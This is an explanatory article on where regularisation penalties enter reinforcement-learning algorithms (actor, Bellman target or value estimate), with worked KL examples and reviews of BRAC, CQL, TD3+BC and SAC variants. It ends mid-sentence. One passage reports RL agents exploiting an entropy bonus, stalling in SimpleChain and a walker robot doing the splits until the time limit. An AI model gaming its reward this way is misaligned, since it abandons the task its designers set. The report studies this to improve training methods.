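# Policy regularisation and value regularisation in reinforcement learning: what each penalises and how they combine

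## Rewards, values, policies and where a penalty can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward that measures how well the action turned out. Over many rounds, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play Go and Atari games, control robots and improve language models' answers.

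An agent that maximises an estimate of future reward will also exploit the errors in that estimate. Many practical methods therefore include a penalty, or regulariser, that keeps the agent more cautious than the estimates alone would make it. Policy regularisation attaches the penalty to the agent's choices: the further they stray from some reference behaviour, the more they cost. Value regularisation attaches it to the estimates of future reward. (Machine learning also uses "regularisation" for general-purpose tools such as weight decay and dropout. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, set those aside and keep the word for techniques peculiar to reinforcement learning, which is the sense that matters here.)

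Policy regularisation and value regularisation overlap. A penalty on the agent's choice of actions can also enter its estimates of future reward, depending on where the algorithm subtracts it.

### States, rewards and values

The task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in a state s, picks an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. The move may be partly random, but its probabilities depend only on s and a, not on earlier steps. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning means finding a policy that collects a lot of reward.

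Later rewards usually count for less. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common default, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. With γ = 1, a reward counts the same whenever it arrives. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from some point on.

Two functions describe how much return to expect. The value V(s) is the average return of an agent that starts in state s and follows its policy from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return if the agent first takes action a in state s, whatever the policy would have done, and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together:

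Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′) over possible next states)

V(s) = average of Q(s, a) over the actions of π

An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. If the agent always takes the best action, the average in the second line becomes a maximum.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that the equation can also be used as a learning rule. An agent that doesn't know the environment's probabilities can take one step, observe r and s′, and move its estimate of V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′), which is called the Bellman target. The reward r is observed but V(s′) is an estimate, so an error in V(s′) passes into V(s), and from there to every state that leads to s.

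### The actor, the critic and the trouble with fixed data

Actor-critic methods split the learner into a critic, which estimates Q, and an actor, which is the policy. Training alternates between moving the critic's estimates towards the Bellman targets for the current policy and shifting the actor's probability towards actions with high estimated Q. The new policy has different values, so the critic has to be updated again.

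This loop is fragile when the agent can't try actions out. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset of transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Hospitals, for example, may have years of treatment records but be unable to experiment on patients. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to the critic being trained only on actions in the dataset, while the Bellman target needs the value of whatever action the current policy would take at s′. That action may not appear in the data, so the critic has to extrapolate. Some of its estimates are too high, and the actor, which maximises Q, moves towards those actions. The next round of targets then carries the overestimates back to earlier states. An agent with access to the environment would eventually take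 the overrated action, receive a poor reward and correct the estimate, but an agent with a fixed dataset can't.

The clearest reason for a penalty is that the training data is fixed. Another reason arises when language models are trained against a learned or programmed measure of quality, because the policy may drift towards text that scores well but is not good.

### The reference policy and the KL divergence

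A penalty on the agent's choices compares them with a reference policy, written μ(a|s) below. In offline learning the reference is normally the behaviour policy, which collected the data. That policy may not be known exactly, particularly if the data came from several people or programs, so *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) fits an approximation to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood and calls it the cloned policy. In language-model training the reference is usually an earlier copy of the model. This copy can be updated during training. For example, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses whichever recent checkpoint generated the text.

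The commonest measure of distance between the two policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. At a given state it is

KL(π ‖ μ) = sum over actions of π(a) × ln( π(a) / μ(a) )

or, put differently, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over the actions that π takes. It is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. Suppose there are two actions. A policy that splits 50/50 has a divergence of 1.61 from a reference that splits 99/1, because half the time it takes an action that the reference almost never takes. Swap the roles, so that the policy splits 99/1 and the reference 50/50, and the divergence is only 0.64. If the reference gives an action probability zero and the policy does not, the divergence is infinite. So a KL penalty is hardest on actions that the reference makes very rare, which is also where the data have least to offer.

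A coefficient β sets how much reward each unit of divergence cancels. With β = 1, one unit of KL cancels one unit of reward. Some methods cap the divergence instead of penalising it, but the two approaches are closely related. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) shows that solving the capped problem introduces a Lagrange multiplier, which plays the role of β.

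Besides KL, Wu and colleagues define penalties from the kernel maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance, two other ways to compare distributions. Methods with deterministic policies often use the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. When the reference μ gives every action equal probability, KL(π ‖ μ) equals a constant minus the entropy of π, so an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random, is a KL penalty towards the uniform policy.

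### Three places for a penalty

The losses now fit in two lines. Q(s, π) is the average of Q(s, a) over actions drawn from π, Q(s, μ) is the same average under the reference μ, and KL(s) is the KL divergence between π and μ at state s. Training averages both lines over the transitions (s, a, r, s′) in the data.

Actor: choose π to maximise  Q(s, π) − β₁ KL(s)

Critic: choose Q to minimise  ( r + γ [ Q̄(s′, π) − β₂ KL(s′) ] − Q(s, a) )² + β₃ [ Q(s, π) − Q(s, μ) ]

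Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic Q, and training treats it as a constant while adjusting Q. When all three coefficients are zero, these are the ordinary actor-critic losses. Each nonzero coefficient adds a penalty in one place.

**The policy-only penalty** has β₁ above zero and the other two at zero. The actor is penalised for departing from the reference at the current state, but the critic evaluates the resulting policy by reward alone, with no penalty for departures. *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) is a recent example. Its critic minimises the standard Bellman error, and only the actor's loss includes a behaviour-cloning term, which pulls the policy towards the recorded actions.

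**The target penalty** has β₂ above zero, normally with β₁ at the same value. The divergence at s′ now comes off the Bellman target, so it lowers Q(s, a), which lowers the targets of the states before s, and so on back. Wu and colleagues write out what such a critic is estimating:

V(s) = average of the sum over t of γᵗ × [ r_t − β KL(s_t) ]

The divergence is now part of the reward, so a departure that the policy will make ten steps from now counts against the action that leads towards it, discounted by γ¹⁰. Q(s, a) takes the action a as given, so it includes no penalty for the choice at s, only penalties from s′ onwards. The penalty at s comes from the actor's own term, which is why Wu and colleagues keep that term in both of their variants and switch only the critic's penalty on or off.

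Entropy methods had already used both arrangements. Wu and colleagues compare the target penalty to soft actor-critic, which adds entropy to the Bellman target, and the policy-only penalty to the earlier A3C, which adds an entropy bonus only to the policy update.

**The value-estimate penalty** applies when β₃ is above zero. Its best-known form is conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues. The term lowers Q for actions that are likely under the current policy and raises it for actions in the data. Where the current policy matches the data, the two effects cancel. Where the policy has moved to actions outside the data, the estimates for those actions fall until the squared error balances the penalty. This formulation contains no divergence term. The actor can then maximise Q with no penalty of its own, as in ordinary online learning. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025)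 makes this point about CQL, although Eysenbach and colleagues note that some implementations regularise the actor too.

Both critic-side penalties spread backwards through the Bellman equation, since a lower value at one state lowers the targets of the states that lead to it. They differ in what the critic's output means. Under a target penalty, the critic estimates reward minus the penalties for departures, a well-defined quantity that it would get right with enough data and computation. Under a value-estimate penalty, the critic estimates plain reward, and the penalty biases the estimate by design. In CQL, this bias is meant to keep the policy's estimated value no higher than its true value.

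### One name for two of them

The literature uses "value regularisation" for both the target penalty and the value-estimate penalty, sometimes within one paper. *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Global-to-Local Value Regularization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses it for both. Its survey of earlier work describes value regularisation methods as those that learn conservative value functions for actions outside the data, as CQL does, but its own algorithm adds a KL term to the rewards, which is a target penalty. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) puts both under a single heading, starting with a distance between policies that enters the objective or the reward and then giving CQL as an instance. *Offline RL with No OOD Actions* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase in the name of its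 framework, Implicit Value Regularization, and derives from it algorithms that learn from recorded actions only.

Other authors use "value regularisation" only for the penalty on value estimates. Prudencio and colleagues define it as an extra term in the critic's loss that makes the critic's estimates more conservative. *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses the phrase for assigning lower values to actions outside the data, then refines the idea so that actions inside the data keep their ordinary Bellman updates.

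The term "policy regularisation" is slightly less ambiguous, but papers still use it differently. In their survey, Prudencio and colleagues class a divergence from the behaviour policy under "policy constraints" and reserve "policy regularization" for terms that need not involve the behaviour policy, such as an entropy bonus. Wu and colleagues use "policy regularization" for that divergence.

The framework of Wu and colleagues is called BRAC, for behavior regularized actor critic. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor, ReBRAC, which uses squared distance in place of KL. BRAC used the same penalty coefficient for the actor and the critic, whereas ReBRAC gives each its own, so the penalty can be strong in the Bellman target and weak in the policy update, or the reverse.

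| Placement | Coefficient | BRAC | ReBRAC | CQL literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-only penalty | β₁ | policy regularization | actor penalization | policy regularization, actor regularizer |
| Target penalty | β₂, usually with β₁ | value penalty | critic penalization | no standard name; KL control is an example |
| Value-estimate penalty | β₃ | not part of the framework | no separate name | critic regularization, Q-value regularizer |

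The labels "critic penalization" and "critic regularization" refer to different terms. ReBRAC's critic penalty is part of the target inside the squared error. The critic regularisation that Eysenbach and colleagues analyse changes the critic's training so that it predicts smaller returns for unseen actions. They exclude KL control from that class because it regularises both the actor and the reward function. Tarasov and colleagues make the distinction less clear when they mention CQL in passing as one of the algorithms that restrict only the critic. When a new paper uses any of these names, it helps to check whether the extra term in the critic's loss is inside the Bellman target or separate from it.

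### A two-step example

Even in a problem with only two decisions, changing where the penalty enters can reverse a preference while the penalty and its coefficient stay the same. Suppose γ = 1, so there is no discounting, and the KL coefficient is 1.

The agent starts at A, where the reference policy goes left or right with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 0.3 and ends the episode. Going right gives no reward and leads to B. At B, the reference policy takes one action with probability 0.99, for a reward of 0, and the other with probability 0.01, for a reward of 3. Both actions end the episode. An agent that followed the reference policy at B would receive 0.03 on average, while an agent with no penalty would always take the rarer action and receive 3.

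The calculation needs one formula. At a single state, which policy maximises average value minus β times the divergence from μ? Zhang gives the classical answer:

π*(a) = μ(a) × exp( Q(a)/β ) / Z,  where Z = sum over actions of μ(a) × exp( Q(a)/β )

The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting policy π* is optimal because, for any policy π, the objective (average value minus β KL(π ‖ μ)) equals β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second lowers the objective unless π = π*. The maximum of the objective is therefore β ln Z.

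At B, both actions end the episode, so their values equal their immediate rewards, 0 for the common action and 3 for the rare one. Their weights are 0.99 × exp(0) = 0.99 and 0.01 × exp(3) = 0.201, which sum to Z = 1.191. The rare action therefore has probability 0.201/1.191 = 0.169. The penalty keeps this probability far below 1, but the agent still takes the rare action about seventeen times as often as the reference does.

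The two placements agree up to this point. There are no further states after B, so there are no future charges for the target penalty to add, and the actor's own term is the same in both cases. (A value-estimate penalty would differ already, because it would act on the estimate of 3.)

Under the policy-only penalty, the critic's value estimates include only reward. The value of B is therefore the policy's expected reward there, 0.169 × 3 ≈ 0.506.

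Under the target penalty, the critic also subtracts the divergence at B. The rare action contributes 0.169 × ln(0.169/0.01) = 0.477 and the common one 0.831 × ln(0.831/0.99) = −0.145, which add up to 0.331 after rounding. So B is worth 0.506 − 0.331 = 0.175. The closed formula, ln Z = ln(0.99 + 0.01e³) = 0.175, gives the same value. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) defines the KL-regularised value of a partly written text by the same recursion, working backwards from the last token, and describes it as a soft Bellman update, in which the logarithm of an average of exponentials replaces the usual maximum.

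At A, going left is worth 0.3 under either scheme. Going right gives no immediate reward, so its value is the critic's estimate of B's value. The reference policy gives both actions equal probability, so those probabilities cancel in the formula and only the two exponentials need to be compared.

With the policy-only penalty, the probability of right is exp(0.506) / ( exp(0.506) + exp(0.3) ) = 0.551. The agent prefers to go right.

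With the target penalty, it is exp(0.175) / ( exp(0.175) + exp(0.3) ) = 0.469. The agent prefers to go left.

The rewards, the reference, the coefficient and the behaviour at B are the same in both cases. The preference flips because B is attractive only if the agent then departs far from the reference. The rare action earns 0.506 on average, but taking it that often incurs a divergence penalty of 0.331. At A, the policy-only learner counts the reward but not the penalty, even though the same penalty will restrain it at B. The target-penalty learner counts both, and the difference is less than the sure 0.3. Zhang makes the general point that ordinary action values omit future KL penalties, unlike the values that solve the regularised Bellman equations.

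Which of the two policies is better depends on the score. The policy-only agent earns more reward on average, 0.414 against 0.397, but once the divergence penalties at every step are subtracted, it scores lower, 0.2256 against 0.2393. This shortfall of 0.0137 follows from a standard identity cited in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, which states that any policy's penalised score falls below the best possible by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. The two agents act identically at B, so the whole gap comes from their difference at A (0.551 and 0.469).

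The target-penalty agent is right to avoid B if departing from the reference is undesirable in itself, for example because the data contain little information about what happens there. If the penalty is only meant to keep each policy update small, penalising A for what happens at B seems to count the same penalty twice, and the policy-only agent makes the better choice.

The flip occurs only when the guaranteed reward on the left is between 0.175 and 0.506. Below that range both agents go right, and above it both go left. With the reward fixed at 0.3, the flip occurs for coefficients from about 0.77 to 1.25. With a smaller coefficient, departing from the reference incurs little penalty, so both valuations of B rise towards 3 and both agents go right. With a larger one, the agent at B hardly departs from the reference, both valuations fall towards 0.03, and both agents go left. The placement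 of the penalty decides the outcome only between these extremes, where the agent still departs from the reference but incurs a significant penalty for doing so.

The gap between the two valuations grows with the length of the problem. If we replace B with three copies of itself in a row, each offering the same choice and leading to the next whatever the agent does, the policy-only critic values the chain at 1.52 and the target-penalty critic values it at 0.52. Without discounting, which would shrink the later penalties, each further copy adds 0.331 to the difference.

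The example also assumes that the critic evaluates the policy the agent is learning, as BRAC does. Some methods, which Eysenbach and colleagues call one-step methods, pair a policy-only penalty with a critic that evaluates the reference policy, and then improve on that policy only once. Such a critic would value B at 0.03, the reference policy's average reward there. The agent would then go left, and its values would include no future penalty.

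## The case for penalising only the policy update

In the two-step example, the policy-only agent collected more reward than the target-penalty agent and fell behind only when the divergence penalties were subtracted from its score. People who favour the policy-only penalty think agents should be judged on reward before that subtraction. A robot's owner, for example, wants the task done and doesn't care how far the robot's policy has diverged from any reference policy. On this view, the critic should predict only task reward. The penalty should only restrain the actor's choice at the current state, so that it doesn't shift suddenly to an action whose value is overestimated or settle on a single action too early.

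Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, argue that adding a penalty or bonus to the Bellman target creates an intrinsic reward, which is a reward the agent computes for itself on top of those the task provides. The agent will then seek out or avoid states because of that reward, which changes the task. A term that appears only in the actor's objective doesn't have this effect.

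### Two actor losses with an ordinary critic

A3C, the Atari-playing method from Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, has a policy-only term of this kind. It changes the policy's parameters in the direction

∇ log π(a|s) × ( R − V(s) ) + β ∇H(π(s))

where R adds up to five observed rewards, discounted, and the critic's estimate for the state that follows them. If R exceeds V(s), the action did better than expected and the first term makes it more likely. H is the entropy of the policy at s, so the second term spreads probability back over the other actions. R contains no entropy, and the critic trains towards the same R. Mnih and colleagues found that the entropy term improved exploration because it discouraged the policy from becoming deterministic too soon. They credit the idea to Williams and Peng, who proposed it in 1991.

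The entropy coefficient was 0.01 on Atari. With eighteen possible actions, entropy can't exceed ln 18 ≈ 2.89, so the entropy bonus is equivalent to at most 0.029 of reward at any one state. The bonus could have accumulated to 2.9 over future steps if it had been included in the Bellman target with γ = 0.99.

TD3+BC brings the same arrangement to offline learning. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started from TD3, an online actor-critic method with a deterministic policy, and added a behaviour-cloning term to the actor. The actor chooses π to maximise, on average over the data,

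λ Q(s, π(s)) − ( π(s) − a )²

where a is the recorded action. The critic is TD3's own. *SelfBC* writes out its target, which is r plus γ times the smaller of two critics' estimates at the next state, for the policy's action with a little noise added; *SelfBC* (2024) shows no cloning term anywhere in it. So the critic does have some protection against overestimation (the smaller of two estimates), but none of it comes from the reference policy.

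The weight λ needs some care. If actions lie between −1 and 1, the squared distance is at most 4 in each dimension, while Q can be of any size, depending on the task's rewards. A λ that balances the two terms when Q averages 10 would all but switch off the cloning term when Q averages 1,000. Fujimoto and Gu therefore set

λ = α / ( average of |Q(s, a)| over the data ),  with α = 2.5

They estimate the average on each minibatch and treat it as a constant when computing gradients. Dividing the actor's objective by λ puts it in the form of the losses above, with squared distance in place of KL and β₁ equal to the average of |Q| divided by 2.5. If |Q| averages 250, β₁ is 100, so one unit of squared distance cancels 100 units of value. Doubling every reward doubles both Q and β₁, so the best policy stays the same. But when Q is positive, adding a positive constant to every reward raises the average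 without changing which actions are better, so the pull towards imitation grows.

TD3+BC's performance barely differed between α = 2 and α = 3. It began to fall on some tasks at α = 1, where imitation dominates, and at α = 4, where the Q term does. Without the cloning term, the method failed except on some datasets collected by a random policy. Training took 39 minutes, compared with more than four hours for the CQL code that Fujimoto and Gu ran. They argue for the design on the basis of its simplicity, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

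### Entropy as a cost and entropy as a reward

Simplicity is a reason to try the policy-only penalty first, but the critic might still do better with the penalty in its target. Yu and colleagues tested this using soft actor-critic (SAC), which includes entropy in both the actor's objective, where they call it the entropy cost, and the critic's target, where they call it the entropy reward.

They also warn against treating the entropy cost as a one-step entropy reward. A bonus for the entropy of the next state depends on where the action leads, so it can favour one action over another. The entropy cost depends only on how evenly the policy spreads its probability at the current state, not on which action gets the larger share.

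The main problem with the entropy reward, in their account, is reward inflation. The critic adds the bonus at every step of an episode but not after it ends, because a finished episode has zero value by definition. A positive bonus therefore gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode, whatever the task. With continuous actions, the entropy can also be negative (a probability density can exceed 1), which gives the agent a reason to finish early.

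Their toy task, SimpleChain, shows that an entropy bonus can outweigh the task's own reward. The agent starts at the left end of a row of five nodes and moves left or right, receiving a reward of −0.05 per step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes with a reward of 0. The best policy is to go right every time. Actions are numbers between −1 and 1, and only those of at least 0.8 move the agent right. A policy that picks uniformly has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so with the entropy coefficient fixed at 0.2, it receives a bonus of about 0.14 per step. After the 0.05 penalty, each step gives a net reward of about 0.09, while finishing gives 0.

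The agent can do even better by never reaching the exit. If it picks uniformly among the "left" actions, its entropy is still ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59, which gives a bonus of 0.12 and a net gain of nearly 0.07 per step. At γ = 0.99 that is worth about 6.8 in total, while going straight to the exit is worth less than zero. Episodes stop after 50 steps, but Yu and colleagues follow the usual convention of not treating a time limit as a real ending, so the critic keeps counting the rewards beyond it.

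In the experiment, SAC with the fixed coefficient made hardly any progress and its value estimates kept climbing. SAC normally adjusts the coefficient during training to bring the policy's entropy to a chosen target. With this adjustment switched on, the agent learned to finish every time, but slowly, because the coefficient first had to fall far enough for the bonus to drop below 0.05.

Yu and colleagues tried two fixes for SAC. SACLite removes entropy from the critic's target but keeps it in the actor's objective, which makes it a policy-only method. SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average, so the bonus averages about zero. Both solved SimpleChain with the same settings under which SAC had failed. When they changed the task so that the right-hand node no longer ended the episode, all three methods did equally well. This is what we would expect if reward inflation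 caused SAC's failure, since adding a constant to the reward at every step can't change the best policy if the episode never ends.

A less artificial case is BipedalWalker, where a simulated two-legged robot earns up to 300 for walking to the far end of a course and loses 100 for falling. Yu and colleagues found that after two million steps of training, the SAC robot was doing the splits. It sat on the ground with its legs apart, safe from falling, and collected the entropy bonus until the time limit. This behaviour had started at around one million steps. The bonus had become very small by two million, but the policy still took a long time to recover. Policies trained with SACLite and SACZero dropped the same behaviour quickly.

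### Twenty-six control tasks

The wider benchmark compared the three methods on 26 continuous-control tasks, with nine random seeds for each and a starting coefficient of 1. Yu and colleagues report the results as learning curves, so readers have to compare the methods by which curve is higher.

| Tasks | Can the task itself end an episode? | SACLite compared with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 robot-arm tasks | No | Much better at pushing and at pick-and-place |
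| 4 Box2D tasks (two walkers, a lunar lander, a racing car) | Yes | Consistently good, while SAC depended more on its starting coefficient |
| 4 MuJoCo locomotion tasks | In three of the four | No clear difference |
| 8 DeepMind control tasks | No | Much better on three, almost the same on five |
| 6 Safety Gym tasks | No | Faster on four; on the other two SAC struggled and still broke the safety limit at the end |

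The entropy reward gave no clear advantage in any of the five groups. Yu and colleagues had already used the same settings for these tasks, and SAC generally performs reasonably well with them, so it's hard to blame the result on poor settings for SAC.

Reward inflation can't be the whole explanation, because several of SAC's worst results came on tasks with no natural ending. Yu and colleagues offer two others. First, SAC keeps adjusting the coefficient during training, so the critic's target keeps moving. Second, the entropy reward makes some transitions look better than others, which obscures the task reward even when the entropy reward averages zero. SACZero removes the drift in the average entropy reward but not this second effect. It matched SACLite on the pushing task, which suggests that the moving target was the problem there. It did clearly worse than SACLite on the sliding and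 pick-and-place tasks, where the entropy reward itself seems to interfere with learning.

Yu and colleagues tested the common argument that the entropy reward produces policies that cope better with surprises. They trained agents to cross a small two-dimensional map, then put an L-shaped obstacle in the way. Over 500 episodes, SAC scored 9.46 and SACLite scored 9.68. The gap is small and this is a single task, but the result gives no sign that robustness depends on entropy in the critic.

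Yu and colleagues claim that if the aim is task reward, most of the benefit of entropy comes through the actor, and adding it to the critic has a drawback that people tend to overlook. They don't claim that maximising reward plus entropy is a mistaken goal.

### The earlier comparison, and a question of sign

An older experiment found no such disadvantage. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, call the policy-only version "naive" and the version with the penalty in the returns "proper". Both multiply ∇ log π by how much better the return was than expected, and both subtract the gradient of the divergence at the current state. The proper version also subtracts the divergences at later steps from the return. They ran both on Atari with A2C, a synchronous form of A3C, for 320 million frames with three seeds and a penalty coefficient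 of 0.01. The proper version did as well as the naive one, or possibly better, even though they had tuned the settings only for the naive one.

Yu and colleagues count six games in this test and call it inconclusive. They also cite a comparison by Vieillard and colleagues (2020) that found no significant benefit from regularising the critic on one Atari game, and a benefit on a pole-balancing task only with certain settings. The results can be reconciled by the difference in coefficients. At a coefficient of 0.01, the bonus is tiny at each step and stays at the same scale throughout training. Yu and colleagues began with a coefficient a hundred times larger and let it fall, which leaves much more room for error in the critic's estimates.

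Another experiment by Schulman and colleagues limits what we can conclude from SimpleChain. They compared two versions of Q-learning on Atari, one with an entropy bonus in the target and one with a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. The two differ only by a constant at each step, equal to the coefficient times the logarithm of the number of actions. The entropy version did slightly better than standard Q-learning and the KL version did worse. Schulman and colleagues explain that a positive constant encourages longer episodes, so the apparent benefit of entropy may have come from the constant.

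The same switch from a bonus to a KL penalty also fixes the SimpleChain example. The uniform policy then receives no penalty and every other policy receives some, so waiting earns no bonus. With the coefficient still at 0.2, staying on the left forever is worth about −7.1, while going straight to the exit loses at most about 2, so an agent with a KL target penalty would finish. The example therefore counts against a target *bonus*. A KL target penalty does not inflate values, but because it can never be negative, it always gives the agent some reason to end the episode, which is harmful when the task is to keep going.

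### Separate coefficients in discrete soft actor-critic

SAC works well when actions are continuous, but its version for discrete actions does poorly on Atari. To find out why, Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani (2025), in *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, gave the actor and the critic separate entropy coefficients. When they set the critic's coefficient to zero and changed nothing else, performance improved substantially across 20 Atari games, with five seeds for each. The modified method had a typical score of 0.92, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level, compared with 0.78 for DQN, a standard method for discrete actions. Performance also improved on 20 console games with many more actions.

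Earlier researchers had blamed other parts of the method, such as taking the smaller of two critics' estimates or holding the entropy target fixed. Asad and colleagues tested both explanations. With no entropy in the critic and a fixed entropy target, the method beat the earlier repairs whether it used one critic or two.

The large gap appears when the coefficient is adjusted automatically during training. When Asad and colleagues instead fixed the coefficient at a value tuned for each game, the method performed well with or without entropy in the critic. This fits Yu and colleagues' suspicion about moving targets and the near tie that Schulman and colleagues found with a fixed coefficient. A policy-only term seems to be the safer choice when the coefficient is untuned or changes during training. These experiments give little reason to prefer either placement when the coefficient is fixed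 and well chosen.

Discrete SAC needed the entropy term in its actor. When Asad and colleagues removed entropy from both the actor and the critic, it scored about zero. Some of their other methods did well without entropy, provided the actor took ten gradient steps per update instead of one, and the best of these scored 1.12. Those methods still restrain the policy update because, unlike discrete SAC, they keep each new policy close to the previous one.

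### What does the policy-only agent maximise?

Schulman and colleagues called one version "naive" for a theoretical reason. They suggest thinking of the KL term as a penalty for "mental effort". The naive update counts the effort of the present choice but not the effort that choice will require later, so it is not the gradient of reward minus all the penalties. It isn't the gradient of reward alone either, because it subtracts the present penalty. In general, if the reference policy is fixed, the policy-only agent does not maximise any single penalised return.

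Penalising only the policy update leads to an equilibrium in which the policy at each state makes the best trade-off between value and divergence, given how the agent will behave at every other state. If the problem has a fixed number of steps, there is exactly one such policy, and we can find it by working backwards from the last step, as in the two-step example. If the problem has no last step, there can be several.

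A single state is enough to show it. Suppose the agent can stay, for a reward of 0.2, or exit, for a reward of 0 and no further reward. The reference policy gives each action probability 1/2, the coefficient is 1 and γ = 0.99. Exiting is worth 0, so the policy stays with probability σ(Q) = 1/(1 + exp(−Q)), where Q is the value of staying. A critic that forecasts plain reward must then satisfy

Q = 0.2 + 0.99 × σ(Q) × Q

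This has three solutions, at about 0.53, 2.65 and 20. In the lowest, the agent stays 63% of the time and so usually leaves within a few steps. This makes staying worth little, which in turn keeps the agent likely to leave. In the highest, the agent practically never leaves, which makes staying valuable enough to justify the divergence. The middle solution is unstable, so repeated updates take the critic's estimate down to 0.53 if it starts below 2.65 and up to 20 if it starts above. An agent that starts from the reference policy reaches the low solution and collects about 0.33 in total, although 20 was available.

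The target penalty has only one solution here, Q ≈ 0.44, because its Bellman update always brings different starting estimates closer together. However, this solution earns little reward, since the agent stays only 61% of the time and collects about 0.31. The policy still maximises the penalised objective, because staying for ever would incur a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at every step for a reward of 0.2.

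The objection is correct, and Asad and colleagues bound how much it matters in problems with finitely many states and actions. If the actor has an entropy coefficient τ and the critic has none, their methods approach the best possible entropy-regularised value to within a distance proportional to τ, so the error vanishes as τ goes to zero. With equal coefficients, the gap closes even when τ is not zero. However, the bound gives little indication of the error's size at ordinary settings. With τ = 0.01, eighteen actions, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the remaining term is roughly 29,000 before constants, while no value in such a problem can exceed about 103.

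Smaller coefficients also help in the stay-or-exit problem. At 0.1, the two lower solutions disappear, leaving only the one near 20. The difficulty also depends on the reference being fixed. If the reference is the agent's own previous policy, the divergence falls to zero once the policy stops changing, so the penalty slows learning but doesn't change which policies it can settle on. In the example, each update would make staying a little more likely, until the agent almost never left.

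The objection is most serious for a method such as TD3+BC, where the reference is a fixed dataset and the penalty is meant to stay strong. Even there, a defender can reply that the goal was never to maximise the penalised return. As in the two-step example, that reply works only if departing from the reference isn't undesirable in itself. The dependence on the starting point is a defect whether or not the reply works.

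### Weight decay on the policy network

*Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019; published at ICLR 2021) is also often cited in favour of regularising the policy, although it concerns something else, the general-purpose tools that machine learning uses against overfitting. Liu, Li and colleagues applied each tool to the policy network, the value network or both, with four algorithms (A2C, TRPO, PPO and SAC) on six simulated robot tasks. They counted an improvement when the mean return over five seeds, minus one standard deviation, exceeded both the unregularised mean and a minimum level.

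L2 regularisation, or weight decay, which penalises large network parameters, improved results in 58.3% of cases when applied to the policy network, 16.7% when applied to the value network and 37.5% when applied to both. For dropout, which switches off random units during training, the figures were 38.9%, 20.8% and 16.7% respectively. Liu and colleagues concluded that regularising the policy network alone is generally best. They note that the algorithms tested already had other ways of stabilising the value network, which may have left less to gain there.

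These tools can change how an agent behaves. On a humanoid task with PPO, weight decay raised the return from 3,485 to 8,148, while an entropy bonus reached only 3,805. Weight decay also left the policy more random than the entropy bonus did. But weight decay penalises a network's weights and involves no reference policy. A policy network with small weights can still choose actions that are absent from the data, and a value network with small weights can still overrate them. The 58.3% and 16.7% figures compare the effects of applying weight decay to two different networks, so they are not evidence about whether a divergence belongs in the critic's target.

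## The case for carrying the penalty into future values

A policy-only penalty suits people who care about reward and use the penalty to restrain the actor. Others have a reason to dislike the departures themselves. Suppose a hospital's records cover thousands of patients on the usual drugs and only a handful on an unusual combination. A treatment that tends to leave patients needing that combination is risky, even if the treatment itself is commonly prescribed. A critic that predicts only reward misses this risk because it treats its estimate for the rare combination as being as reliable as the others. On this view, the penalty for departing belongs in the objective, and the agent should account for it before reaching the state where it applies.

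The main argument for carrying the penalty into future values is mathematical. Most of the standard theory of MDPs still holds when the penalty is part of the objective, but some of it fails with a policy-only penalty and a fixed reference.

### The regularised Bellman equation

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, begin with the evaluation of a given policy π. They take any guess v at the values of the states and turn it into a new guess, subtracting a penalty Ω at every state:

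T_π v(s) = average of q(s, a) over the actions of π − Ω(π(·|s))

Here q(s, a) is the action value that the Bellman equation gives when v supplies the values of the next states. Ω can be any strongly convex function of the action probabilities, which means that it curves upwards enough for the problem below to have exactly one solution. An ordinary agent would now pick the action with the highest q. The penalised agent picks the best distribution over actions:

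T v(s) = maximum over π of [ average of q(s, a) over the actions of π − Ω(π(·|s)) ]

Convex analysis has a name for the right-hand side: it is the convex conjugate of Ω, evaluated at q. It acts as a softened maximum, and its gradient with respect to q is the maximising policy. When Ω is β KL(π ‖ μ), the solution is the formula from the two-step example, now applied at every state:

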